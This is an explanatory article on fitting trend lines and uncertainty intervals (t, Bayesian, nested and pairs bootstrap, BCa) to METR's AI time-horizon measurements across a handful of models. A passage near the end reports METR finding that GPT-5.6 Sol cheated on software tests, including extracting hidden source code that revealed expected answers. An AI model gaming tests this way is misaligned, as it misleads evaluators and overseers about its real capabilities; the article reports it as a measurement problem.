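# Uncertainty intervals for AI capability trends fitted to few models: bootstrap, Bayesian and model-averaged methods

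## A line through seven AI models and the kinds of interval around it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence often start from a trend line. A forecaster scores several AI models for capability, plots the scores against release dates, fits a line and extends it to estimate when models will reach some milestone. There are usually only five to twenty points, because only a handful of models in any year are frontier models (at or near the best measured capability when they came out) and testing one properly takes a week or more. A line through so few points could easily have come out steeper or flatter, so forecasters put an interval around it, giving a range for the growth rate, the doubling time or the milestone date. The width of that range depends on what the forecaster allows to vary, which differs considerably between methods. The bootstrap refits the line to resampled data, Bayesian methods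 combine the data with prior beliefs, and model averaging mixes several shapes of curve.

The best-known series of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 60-minute horizon has roughly even odds on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself runs. METR finds each horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of known human length. To draw a trend, it then represents each model by one number, its horizon, and one date.

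### From seven horizons to a doubling time

Horizons have grown by multiplication, from minutes to hours, so the line goes through their logarithms. In base 2 an increase of one is a doubling, and the fit for model $i$, released on day $x_i$ with horizon $h_i$, is

$$\log_2 h_i = a + b\,x_i + e_i .$$

Here $a$ is the height of the line on day zero, $b$ is the growth rate in doublings per day, and $e_i$ is the residual, the distance of AI model $i$ above or below the line. Least squares finds the $a$ and $b$ that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. The doubling time is $1/b$. The line reaches a milestone at threshold $T$ on day $(\log_2 T - a)/b$. METR's date for one-month tasks comes from this kind of extrapolation.

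The series below is small enough to work through by hand. The horizons come from the comparison table in METR's January 2026 announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The series includes every model in that table with a horizon on the new suite. OpenAI made o3, GPT-5 and the two oldest models, which are versions of GPT-4. Anthropic made the Claude models. The last column gives the height of the least-squares line on each release day.

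| Model | Release date | Day | Horizon (min) | Log₂ of horizon | Line (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 14 Mar 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 6 Nov 2023 | 237 | 3.6 | 1.85 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 | 75 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 800 | 101 | 6.66 | 117 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 | 172 |
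| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 | 297 |

This example is for teaching and shouldn't be used for forecasting. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite and fits its trends to more than these seven. The table also predates a correction that METR (2026) described in a March post on modelling assumptions, where fixing a mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Later models are missing too. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had reached Claude Mythos Preview by May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains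 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These limitations matter little for comparing methods, as long as every method gets the same seven numbers.

The fit goes as follows. The release days average 625.3 and the logarithms average 5.600. Take each model's distance from the average day and its distance from the average logarithm. The squared day distances add up to 792,683, and the products of the two distances add up to 5,744. The slope is their ratio:

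$$b = \frac{5{,}744}{792{,}683} = 0.00725 \text{ doublings per day}, \qquad \frac{1}{b} = 138 \text{ days}.$$

The line passes through the point of averages, so $a$ is 1.07, which corresponds to a horizon of 2.1 minutes on the day GPT-4 came out. The doubling time from these seven models is 138 days, close to the 131 days METR reports for its larger series of models since 2023 on the same suite. Taking the March correction's full 20% off all five 2025 horizons would lengthen the doubling time only to 146 days.

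Next comes the scatter. The squared misses add up to 1.788. Dividing by 5 (seven points, less two for the intercept and the slope that the data had to supply) and taking the square root gives a residual standard deviation of 0.60 doublings. A typical model, then, sits off the line by a factor of about 1.5. The standard error of the slope is this scatter divided by the square root of the summed squared day distances:

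$$\mathrm{SE}(b) = \frac{0.598}{\sqrt{792{,}683}} = 0.00067 .$$

A 95% interval extends a certain number of standard errors on each side of the estimate. With plentiful data, that number is 1.96. With seven points, the scatter is itself only roughly estimated, and Student's t distribution, which allows for that, gives 2.57 at 5 degrees of freedom. The interval for the slope is then 0.00552 to 0.00897 doublings a day, which corresponds to a doubling time of 111 to 181 days. Using 1.96 instead would give a narrower interval of 117 to 169 days.

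The interval is symmetric in the slope, extending 0.00173 on either side, but asymmetric in days, extending 27 days below the central estimate and 43 above it. The asymmetry comes entirely from taking the reciprocal of the slope, because a given change in slope alters the doubling time by more days when growth is slow than when it is fast. At a slope of zero the doubling time is infinite, so an interval whose slow end is near zero has a very large upper end in days. A common shortcut converts the standard error directly into days and reports 138 plus or minus 33, or 105 to 171, which is too low at both ends.

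### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

The range from 111 to 181 days is a confidence interval. If history were rerun many times with the same seven release dates and the same true growth rate, but with fresh scatter about the line, each rerun would produce a different interval. A 95% confidence procedure produces intervals that contain the true value in 95% of the reruns, and this share is called its coverage. Coverage is a property of the procedure. The single interval from 111 to 181 days either contains the true doubling time or does not, and this definition gives no probability that it does.

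An interval's actual coverage can also be lower than its stated level. The 95% t interval has exactly 95% coverage if the true trend is a straight line in logarithms and the deviations from it are independent across models, normally distributed and equally spread at every date. These conditions are almost impossible to check with seven points.

A credible interval gives the probability that the doubling time lies in some range, which is what most people want to know. It contains a stated share of the posterior probability, which combines a prior (what one believed about the growth rate beforehand) with a likelihood (how probable the observed horizons would be under each possible growth rate). For a straight-line fit, a confidence interval and a credible interval can coincide. If the prior is flat in the intercept, the slope and the logarithm of the scatter, 111 to 181 days is also a 95% credible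 interval. With so few points, though, a less neutral prior can move the ends a long way, so readers need to see the prior.

A prediction interval is a range for a future observation. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the line is at 297 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 165 to 536 minutes. The 95% prediction interval for the horizon of another model released that day is 88 to 1,004 minutes. It is wider because it also accounts for how far an individual model may fall from the line. More data would narrow the confidence interval towards zero width, but the scatter of individual models would still limit how narrow the prediction interval could become. Forecasters can easily use the wrong interval, because published charts tend to shade the confidence interval, while a milestone that depends on an actual model arriving requires the prediction interval.

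### What the two GPT-4 models do to the line

Dropping the two GPT-4 models and fitting the remaining five shortens the estimated doubling time from 138 days to 118 and widens the 95% interval from 111–181 days to about 76–257. Capability would grow more than twentyfold in a year at the fast end of the wider interval and less than threefold at the slow end.

The five points lie closer to their line than the seven did to theirs, and the residual standard deviation halves, from 0.60 to 0.31 doublings. But all five models came out within a nine-month span in 2025, and the squared distances in days from their mean release date add up to 45,470, about a seventeenth of the earlier total. With the dates so close together, the slope is less certain, and its standard error more than doubles, to 0.00144. The interval also has to extend 3.18 standard errors on each side, because Student's t has only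 3 degrees of freedom left.

Statisticians call the underlying quantity leverage. For model $i$ it equals $\tfrac{1}{n} + d_i^2/\sum_j d_j^2$, where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the model's distance in days from the average release date. If the logarithm of a model's horizon changes by one, the line at that model's release date moves by the model's leverage. For a straight line, the leverages always add up to 2. GPT-4 0314 has a leverage of 0.64 and GPT-4 1106 has 0.33. If METR had estimated GPT-4 0314's horizon at 7 minutes instead of 3.5, the doubling time would be 155 days instead of 138. Doubling the horizon of o3, whose release date is near the middle of the dates, would change the doubling time only to 135 days.

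If any one of the five 2025 models is left out, the doubling time stays between 137 and 141 days. Leaving out only GPT-4 0314 gives 113 days, and leaving out only GPT-4 1106 gives 153. OpenAI released these two models eight months apart with nearly the same measured horizon, so the earlier one sits well above the line and the later one well below it. Together they account for 80% of the squared errors, and much of the apparent steadiness of the seven-model fit comes from their two large errors cancelling.

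Those two horizons are also shaky. When METR moved from its older suite to Time Horizon 1.1, the estimate for GPT-4 0314 fell by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-4 1106 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to distrust this part of the scale in particular. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found the curve almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The seven-model series has no model between 3.6 and 60 minutes. If Fithian is right, a fair part of the series' rise happens where a small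 improvement in ability adds many minutes to the horizon, and a model whose ability matches the flat part of the curve could have an estimated horizon almost anywhere in that range.

METR had the same problem at first. In exploratory work, Kwa and colleagues had only the same two GPT-4 versions from 2023, and the error bars on the trend were very wide. The estimated doubling time was about six months using all the models and about three using only those from 2024. They then wrote 66 very short tasks, some of which take a person a second or two, so that they could measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the trend back to 2019. The old models still have high leverage in that fit, but errors in their measured horizons are now small relative to the range the line covers. METR (2026) notes in a January post on the measure's limits that the slope hardly changes whether GPT-2's horizon was half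 a second or three seconds. However, the longer fit assumes that growth in 2019 and growth in 2025 belong to one trend.

### Five sources of error

The analysis so far has accounted only for the scatter of the points around the line. A forecast from a series like this one has at least five sources of error.

- Repeated runs. METR has a model attempt each task several times, and another set of attempts would give slightly different success rates. This error looks small. When METR put o3 through the new suite on two different software platforms, the horizons came out at 116 and 119 minutes. On the older and smaller suite the gap was larger, 94 against 78, though METR suspects that the agent software helped o3 on one of the platforms.
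- Choice of tasks. Another sample of tasks of the same lengths would contain harder or easier ones. METR's March post calls this the main source of uncertainty and puts its effect on a single horizon at often a factor of two in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.5 the 95% interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320.
- Scatter of models about the line. Developers do not release models on a schedule that follows a curve. Claude Opus 4 appeared five weeks after o3 and had a shorter horizon.
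- Trend shape. A straight line in logarithms means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted their data far better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, but they also point out that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential.
- Future change in the trend. Even a perfect description of growth up to November 2025 leaves open whether growth continues at that rate.

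An interval covers only the errors that its method lets vary. The t interval of 111 to 181 days reflects the scatter of models around the line, including run-to-run noise to the extent that it adds to that scatter. It does not properly reflect the choice of tasks, because that error is largely common to all the models. Kwa and colleagues note that a sample of easy tasks raises every horizon together. If it raised them all by the same factor, the line would move up without changing slope, which is why they trust the slope more than any single horizon. But a change of tasks can also tilt the line, and the residuals do not show this. The doubling time for the same seven models is 174 days when fitted to horizons from the older suite and 138 days when fitted to those from the new one. About three quarters of that change in slope comes from the two GPT-4 estimates. METR's bootstrap over task families,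 tasks and runs is designed to include this kind of error, but it keeps the list of models fixed, so it does not include the variation that a different set of releases would have produced.

Both intervals leave out some sources of error. METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly, although most tasks had only a few human attempts and nobody timed some of the longest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, let those times vary. The intervals on individual horizons widened by 14%, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, which is more reassuring about the slope than about any one model. Resampling also cannot settle what the score measures. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real research work are far shorter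 than benchmark horizons and, at OpenAI between June and October 2026, grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. A narrower interval on the benchmark trend would not answer this objection, which may or may not hold for other kinds of work.

Future change is the hardest of the five to quantify, and there is now some evidence that it has happened. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress on Anthropic's internal benchmark index since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment of the true acceleration was wider, between 1.3 and 3 times, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and growth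 in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The index's own interval accounts for neither problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot test the figure. If it is roughly right, the change began about a month before the last of the seven models came out, and an interval computed from those seven could have contained it only by luck.

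## METR's bootstrap over task families, tasks and runs

The interval of 111 to 181 days comes from the scatter of the seven horizons about a line, with the horizons themselves taken as given. METR instead starts from the thousand or more task attempts behind each horizon and estimates how much the trend would change if it had tested the same models on other tasks.

### From attempts to a doubling time

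METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Each task also has a length, which is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, or an estimate where no usable times exist. For each AI model $a$, Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for the probability that the model succeeds at a task of length $t$:

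$$p_a(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_a(\log h_a - \log t)}} .$$

When $t$ equals $h_a$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so $h_a$ is the 50% time horizon. The parameter $\beta_a$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit chooses both to maximize a weighted log-likelihood,

$$\sum_j w_j\Big[S_{aj}\log p_a(t_j) + (1-S_{aj})\log\big(1-p_a(t_j)\big)\Big], \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_j}} ,$$

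where $S_{aj}$ is the share of the model's attempts at task $j$ that passed and $n_j$ is the number of tasks in that task's family. A family is a group of similar tasks. One family, for example, consists of crossword tasks, including building a 3-by-3 puzzle and building a 5-by-5 one. With these weights, a family of 16 tasks counts for as much in total as four families of one task each. This is a compromise between counting all tasks equally and counting all families equally, and not much depends on it. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, found that dropping the weights moved horizons by less than 10%.

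The second stage fits the least-squares line of log horizon against release date described in the previous section. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates enter only at this stage, so the first stage does not assume exponential growth over time.

### The three-level draw

To get an interval, Kwa and colleagues repeated both stages 10,000 times on redrawn data. One repetition goes as follows.

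1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the real suite. Some families will appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks with replacement, as many as the family has.
3. Within each drawn task, draw attempts with replacement in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights, refit the logistic curve for every model and record the horizons.
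5. Fit a line through the logarithms of the new horizons and record the doubling time.

The interval for the trend is the middle 95% of the 10,000 doubling times, and the interval for each model is the middle 95% of that model's horizons. Reproducing METR's analysis takes about 300,000 logistic fits. In its January post on the measure's limits, METR gave this as one reason for keeping the curve so simple.

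At one time, METR's code did not reweight the redrawn data (step 4), and Kwa and colleagues used the problem to test AI models on real internal work. Someone who maintained the code fixed it in 20 minutes, while an outside contractor took 113 minutes and got a quarter of the marks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 scored zero on all their attempts.

METR resamples families before tasks because a model that can build one crossword can probably build the others. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the 228 tasks of the current suite, and the largest has about 20 tasks. If METR drew 228 tasks directly, a 20-task family would be missing from about one bootstrap sample in a billion. When METR draws families first, that family is missing from 37% of samples. The higher figure better reflects how the suite was made, since another team might not have chosen to write crossword tasks. A bootstrap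 that ignored families would treat 20 versions of one idea as 20 independent pieces of evidence, and its interval would be too narrow.

Repeated attempts at the same task are also far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if they were independent and the fitted probabilities were right, the attempts would all pass or all fail for about 60% of model-task pairs. In the data, this happens for 83%. In an example from METR's tracker, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is around its horizon. It never succeeded at another third and had mixed results on the rest, whereas eight independent attempts with a 50% chance of success would all have the same result less than 1% of the time.

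The nested bootstrap handles identical repeat attempts well. If all eight attempts at a task give the same result, resampling them gives that result again, so they aren't counted as eight independent findings, and the interval's width has to come from resampling families and tasks. If anything, resampling at three levels makes the interval slightly too wide, because a family's observed results already contain the noise from its tasks and attempts, and resampling at the two lower levels adds that noise again.

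### The published intervals

Kwa and colleagues' original estimate was 207 days. The other rows below come from METR's January 2026 announcement, which compares the old suite of 170 tasks with the new suite of 228.

| Data | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 | 166–240 |
| Old suite, models since 2019 | 196 | 162–223 |
| Old suite, models since 2023 | 165 | 129–211 |
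| New suite, models since 2023 | 131 | 107–161 |
| Old suite, models since 2024 | 109 | none printed |
| New suite, models since 2024 | 89 | none printed |

METR published the often-quoted 89-day figure without an interval. Kwa and colleagues had reported low confidence in their own trend for 2024 and 2025 because only seven frontier models fell in that period. The five-model fit in the previous section, which used only 2025 releases, had an interval of 76 to 257 days. The interval for METR's series since 2024 should be narrower because the series spans about two years instead of nine months, but the table doesn't show how much narrower.

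The intervals in the first two rows are skewed in an unexpected direction. A doubling time is the reciprocal of a slope, so its interval normally extends further above the estimate than below it, but 166 to 240 days extends 41 days below and 33 above. A percentile interval takes its shape from the bootstrap draws, and some draws evidently gave very steep lines, which mean short doubling times. The most likely cause is GPT-2. METR could not run it in its agent software, so it scored GPT-2 as zero on every task except the 66 very short ones. GPT-2 passed about 40% of those 66 tasks, which come from only five families. A draw that overrepresents the families GPT-2 did worst on would give it a very short horizon and make the fitted line steeper. This explanation is a guess, because Kwa and colleagues do not discuss the skew.

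Intervals for single models are much wider. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, or from about half the estimate to more than twice the estimate. On the old suite it was wider still, at 110 to 1,268 minutes around an estimate of 289. The upper end fell after METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

The improvement did not last. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and resampling cannot add one, so the upper end of 66 hours comes from the tail of the logistic curve, beyond the longest task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. With so few long tasks, a handful can move a horizon by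 hours. When Barry left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks.

### Errors that models share

METR estimates the doubling time to within roughly 20%, although single horizons are uncertain by a factor of two. This is partly because horizons in the 2025 paper rise from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, nearly 12 doublings, so an error of one doubling at either end is comparatively small. Kwa and colleagues also point to task error that the models share. An easy or hard set of tasks moves every horizon together, which affects the doubling time less than the horizons themselves.

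A comparison of two models shows why that helps. GPT-4 0314 and Claude Opus 4.5, the first and last of the seven-model series, have horizons of 3.5 and 320 minutes. These are 6.5 doublings apart over 986 days, so the doubling time is 151 days. If METR had drawn harder tasks and both horizons had come out half as long, they would still be 6.5 doublings apart and the doubling time would not change. If the harder tasks had halved only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, the doubling time would be 179 days, and if they had halved only GPT-4's, it would be 131 days.

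The same holds for any number of models. Write $y_i$ for the log horizon of model $i$ and $d_i$ for its distance in days from the average release date. Lowering every log horizon by the same amount $c$ gives the slope

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i\,(y_i - c)}{\sum_i d_i^2} = \frac{\sum_i d_i\,y_i}{\sum_i d_i^2} = b ,$$

because the $d_i$ add up to zero. The 2025 paper contains a real case of something close to this. Kwa and colleagues also computed the horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. These horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, yet their doubling time is 204 days against 207.

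Kwa and colleagues compared each model's success rate on each task with the rate predicted from the model's horizon and the task's length. Across tasks, the correlation between two models' deviations from these predictions averages 0.38, so tasks that are unexpectedly hard for one model have a moderate tendency to be unexpectedly hard for others. If the errors in two horizons have that same correlation, the error in the gap between them is about a fifth smaller than it would be with independent errors ($\sqrt{1-0.38} = 0.79$).

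The seven-model series gives a rough idea of the effect on a trend. METR published an interval for each of the seven horizons. The calculation here treats each interval as reflecting a normal error in the log horizon, assumes the same correlation between every pair of errors, and carries the errors through to the slope. The estimated doubling time is 138 days whatever correlation is assumed.

| Correlation between models' errors | 95% interval for the doubling time (days) |
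|---|---|
| 0 | 119–165 |
| 0.38 | 122–158 |
| 1 | 135–142 |

These ranges reflect only the choice of tasks and attempts. They leave out the scatter of models about the trend line, which the t interval of 111 to 181 days measures. If nearly all the task error were shared across models, the choice of tasks would add almost no uncertainty to the doubling time.

METR's own doubling-time interval for models since 2023 on the new suite is 107 to 161 days. It is about a third wider in slope than the interval in the top row of this table, although it uses more models. The comparison is rough because the two series differ, but it shows no sign of errors cancelling on a large scale.

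One explanation is that the horizon estimates for models far apart in ability depend on different tasks. GPT-4's estimate depends heavily on tasks of a few minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's on tasks of several hours. A bootstrap draw with easy short tasks and hard long ones lengthens GPT-4's horizon, shortens Opus 4.5's and flattens the trend line. The January change of task suite made the line steeper. The two GPT-4 estimates fell, while o3's rose by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%.

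Another possible explanation is that METR runs the bootstrap "independently for each LLM", as Barry's note states. This makes no difference to the interval on a single model's horizon. But if METR also bootstraps the trend this way, each model gets its own resampled task suite, the simulated trend lines never include the error that models share, and the interval on the slope is wider than the 2025 paper's argument implies. Neither the paper nor the note specifies how METR computed the trend interval. The cancellation argument is right in principle, but the width of the published interval is not evidence for it.

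When two models are tested on the same tasks, the uncertainty in comparing them is also somewhat smaller than their separate intervals suggest, according to METR's January post on the measure's limits. METR still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. When METR ran o3 on two software platforms, the intervals on the old tasks were 49 to 171 minutes and 39 to 150 minutes. These overlap almost entirely, yet a paired test comparing o3's scores task by task found a statistically significant difference. The separate intervals were misleading because they allow for a different set of tasks, while both platforms used the same ones.

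### What every draw has in common

The bootstrap interval shows only how much the result might vary if METR tested the same models in the same way on other tasks from the same source. All 10,000 draws use the same list of models, release dates and human task times, and each fits a logistic success curve and a straight line through the log horizons. If growth is faster than exponential, the interval doesn't account for it.

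The bootstrap also keeps METR's scoring rules fixed, and for recent models those rules can matter more than anything the bootstrap varies. In June, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on its standard agent software. METR counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's time horizon is either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The gap is 4.6 doublings, or about 600 days of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's ability.

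METR warns against reading the new doubling time of 131 days as agreement with the old estimate, although it falls just inside the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes the doubling times that an entirely new set of tasks might give, whereas the new suite kept 155 of the old 170 tasks, 53 of them with edits, and added 73. Because the suites share so many tasks, the two estimates should have been closer together than the interval suggests.

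If the two task suites were unrelated, the gap between 165 and 131 days would be about 1.4 standard errors, according to a rough calculation that treats the slope as an average over independent tasks and ignores the slight difference between the two sets of models. Allowing for the shared tasks raises the gap to about 3 standard errors, or about 2 if the edited tasks count as new. Chance in picking tasks could produce a gap that large, but it would be unusual. METR concludes that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the quantity it estimates has itself changed a little. Redrawing the old suite could not have revealed this change, because every redraw contains only old tasks. The mix of tasks changed again in November, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, which has much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, more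 open-ended ones. The intervals above should therefore not be applied to that update.

### Changing the success curve

Barry's March note explains the fitting mistake behind the correction of up to 20%. Until 3 March 2026, the first stage penalized steep success curves, a form of regularization (a way to keep estimates from becoming extreme). The penalty made all the curves too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones. This pattern makes growth look faster than it was. The bootstrap did not reveal the error because all 10,000 draws went through the same penalized fit. Every doubling time in the table of published intervals dates from before the correction.

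The logistic curve causes a similar problem. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so failures there carry a heavy penalty in the likelihood. A failure at a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure at even odds. Models do occasionally fail easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. For a model near the top of the suite's difficulty range, few harder tasks keep the far end of the curve low, so the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

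Barry showed the effect by altering the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Barry then tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. Some capped the success rate just below 100%, some had thicker tails, and others used smoothing or running averages with no set formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The horizons of most other models varied less. To see which curves predicted best, Barry left out one task family at a time, refitted, and compared the predictions with the actual results on that family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate $\beta_a$ for each model adds more noise than information.

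METR's reply to worries about such choices, as Barry puts it, is that reasonable alternatives generally stay inside its intervals. This is mostly right for horizons, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because nearly any estimate for Opus 4.6 will fit between 5 and 66 hours. The interval is also meant to allow for luck in the choice of tasks, and bias from the curve adds to that error. Most of the alternatives lowered recent horizons, by as much as 35%. Barry is least sure about the effect of noise in the human task times, which is probably in the same direction.

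The trend changes less than the horizons themselves. Reducing all five 2025 horizons in the seven-model series by 35%, a larger cut than in Barry's results for most models, lengthens the doubling time from 138 days to 155. That is still inside both the t interval and METR's interval.

Nguyen and Fithian did find horizons outside METR's intervals. The flexible curve that they put in place of the logarithm of human time is a single increasing function $f$, the same for every AI:

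$$\log\frac{p_a(t)}{1-p_a(t)} = \alpha_a - \beta\, f(\log_2 t) .$$

Here $\alpha_a$ is the overall ability of model $a$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR had considered flexible curves before, and Barry had tried fitting a separate one to each model, which didn't improve accuracy. Pooling the models gives enough data to estimate the curve's shape, including the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A second version also gives each task and each family its own difficulty and allows repeated attempts to agree more often than they would by chance. On task families held out of the fit, both versions had better point scores than the shared-steepness logistic curve on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Their estimates changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

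The two GPT-4 versions, at about 3.5 minutes, are in that range and together have almost half of the total leverage in the seven-model series. An error in the curve that is harmless for most models can therefore still matter for a trend that starts in 2023. The evidence is weaker for individual models than for all of them pooled, since most of their individual differences in accuracy are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

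Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled their ability estimates $\alpha_a$ to match METR's horizons, the two series almost coincided, with an $R^2$ of 0.996. METR's numbers evidently track ability on the suite very closely, even where the conversion into human minutes is doubtful, which supports the view that models are improving steadily. But the horizon is measured in human minutes, so its doubling time depends on the conversion. Nguyen and Fithian warn that $f$ could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than today's, and that checks that assume a straight line would not detect the change.

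## Bootstrapping the models themselves: coverage with five to twenty points

METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and keeps the list of models fixed. To capture how models scatter around the trend, a forecaster has to resample the models, which takes only a table of their dates and horizons and a few lines of code. Hesterberg (2014) argues in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that people are wrong to prefer the bootstrap to textbook formulas when they have little data, because the most common bootstrap interval performs worst when the sample is small.

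### Redrawing models, residuals or signs

Every version generates artificial data sets, refits the line to each one and records the slope. The versions differ in what they redraw.

Pairs resampling draws whole models, keeping each model's date and horizon together. For the seven-model series, it makes seven draws with replacement, so GPT-5 might appear three times and o3 not at all.

Residual resampling keeps the seven release dates. The residuals of the original fit are, in date order, +0.74, −0.94, −0.33, +0.31, −0.21, +0.32 and +0.11 doublings. At each date, the method adds one of these seven numbers, drawn at random with replacement, to the fitted line's value. One artificial data set might put Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.94 doublings below the line, using the residual from GPT-4 1106.

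The wild bootstrap leaves each residual at its own date and flips its sign with probability one half. GPT-4 0314 is then always 0.74 doublings above or below the line.

All three methods assume that the models' deviations are independent. Residual resampling also assumes a straight trend and equal scatter at every date, because it moves residuals freely between dates. The wild bootstrap drops the assumption of equal scatter. Pairs resampling needs neither equal scatter nor an exactly straight trend, but it treats the models and their release dates as random draws from a population of possible releases. *Bootstrapping Regression Models* (Freedman, 1981) proved that bootstrapping least squares is valid in large samples, both with fixed predictors and with randomly sampled pairs, but this gives little assurance for a trend fitted to seven points.

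Hesterberg's general rule is to resample the way the data arose, while holding fixed what is already known from the data about precision. In a regression on date, that means the spread of the dates, which the forecaster knows exactly. Pairs resampling lets that spread vary between resamples, which can cause serious problems when there are few points.

The seven-model series shows how. Ignoring order, the number of distinct resamples is

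$$\binom{13}{7} = 1{,}716 ,$$

so 10,000 draws mostly repeat one another. A resample contains neither GPT-4 model with probability $(5/7)^7$, about 9.5%, and its slope then comes entirely from nine months of 2025. Another 49% of resamples contain one GPT-4 model and not the other. Since leaving out GPT-4 0314 gives a doubling time of 113 days and leaving out GPT-4 1106 gives 153, the redrawn slopes gather in clumps. A rough count over these groups puts the middle 95% of doubling times at about 105 to 160 days. Those ends depend heavily on how often the draw happens to omit one of two old models.

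### Turning redrawn slopes into an interval

The percentile interval is the simplest bootstrap interval, and METR uses it for its doubling times. It runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the redrawn estimates. It is accurate if, on some scale, the estimate is unbiased and normally distributed with a known, constant spread. That scale doesn't need to be identified, because the same estimates mark the ends of the interval on any scale. For example, taking percentiles of the slopes and then their reciprocals gives the same interval as taking percentiles of the doubling times.

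The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, also reads two percentiles off the redrawn estimates, but it adjusts which two. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ for −1.96 or +1.96. In place of the percentile $\Phi(z)$, BCa uses

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0+z}{1-\hat a\,(z_0+z)}\right).$$

The constant $z_0$ measures median bias and is zero if half the redrawn estimates fall below the original one. The acceleration, $\hat a$, measures how quickly the estimate's standard error changes as the true value changes. Forecasters usually compute it by leaving out one observation at a time. BCa assumes that these two constants account for all the error in the percentile interval.

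For the seven-model series, BCa's acceleration constant is about −0.09, nearly all of it due to GPT-4 0314. With the bias correction $z_0$ set to zero, BCa replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the 0.9th and 95.2nd. Both ends move towards slower growth, which is reasonable for a distribution with a long tail on that side. BCa corrects for asymmetry, but Hesterberg points out that it does not adjust for an interval that is too narrow overall.

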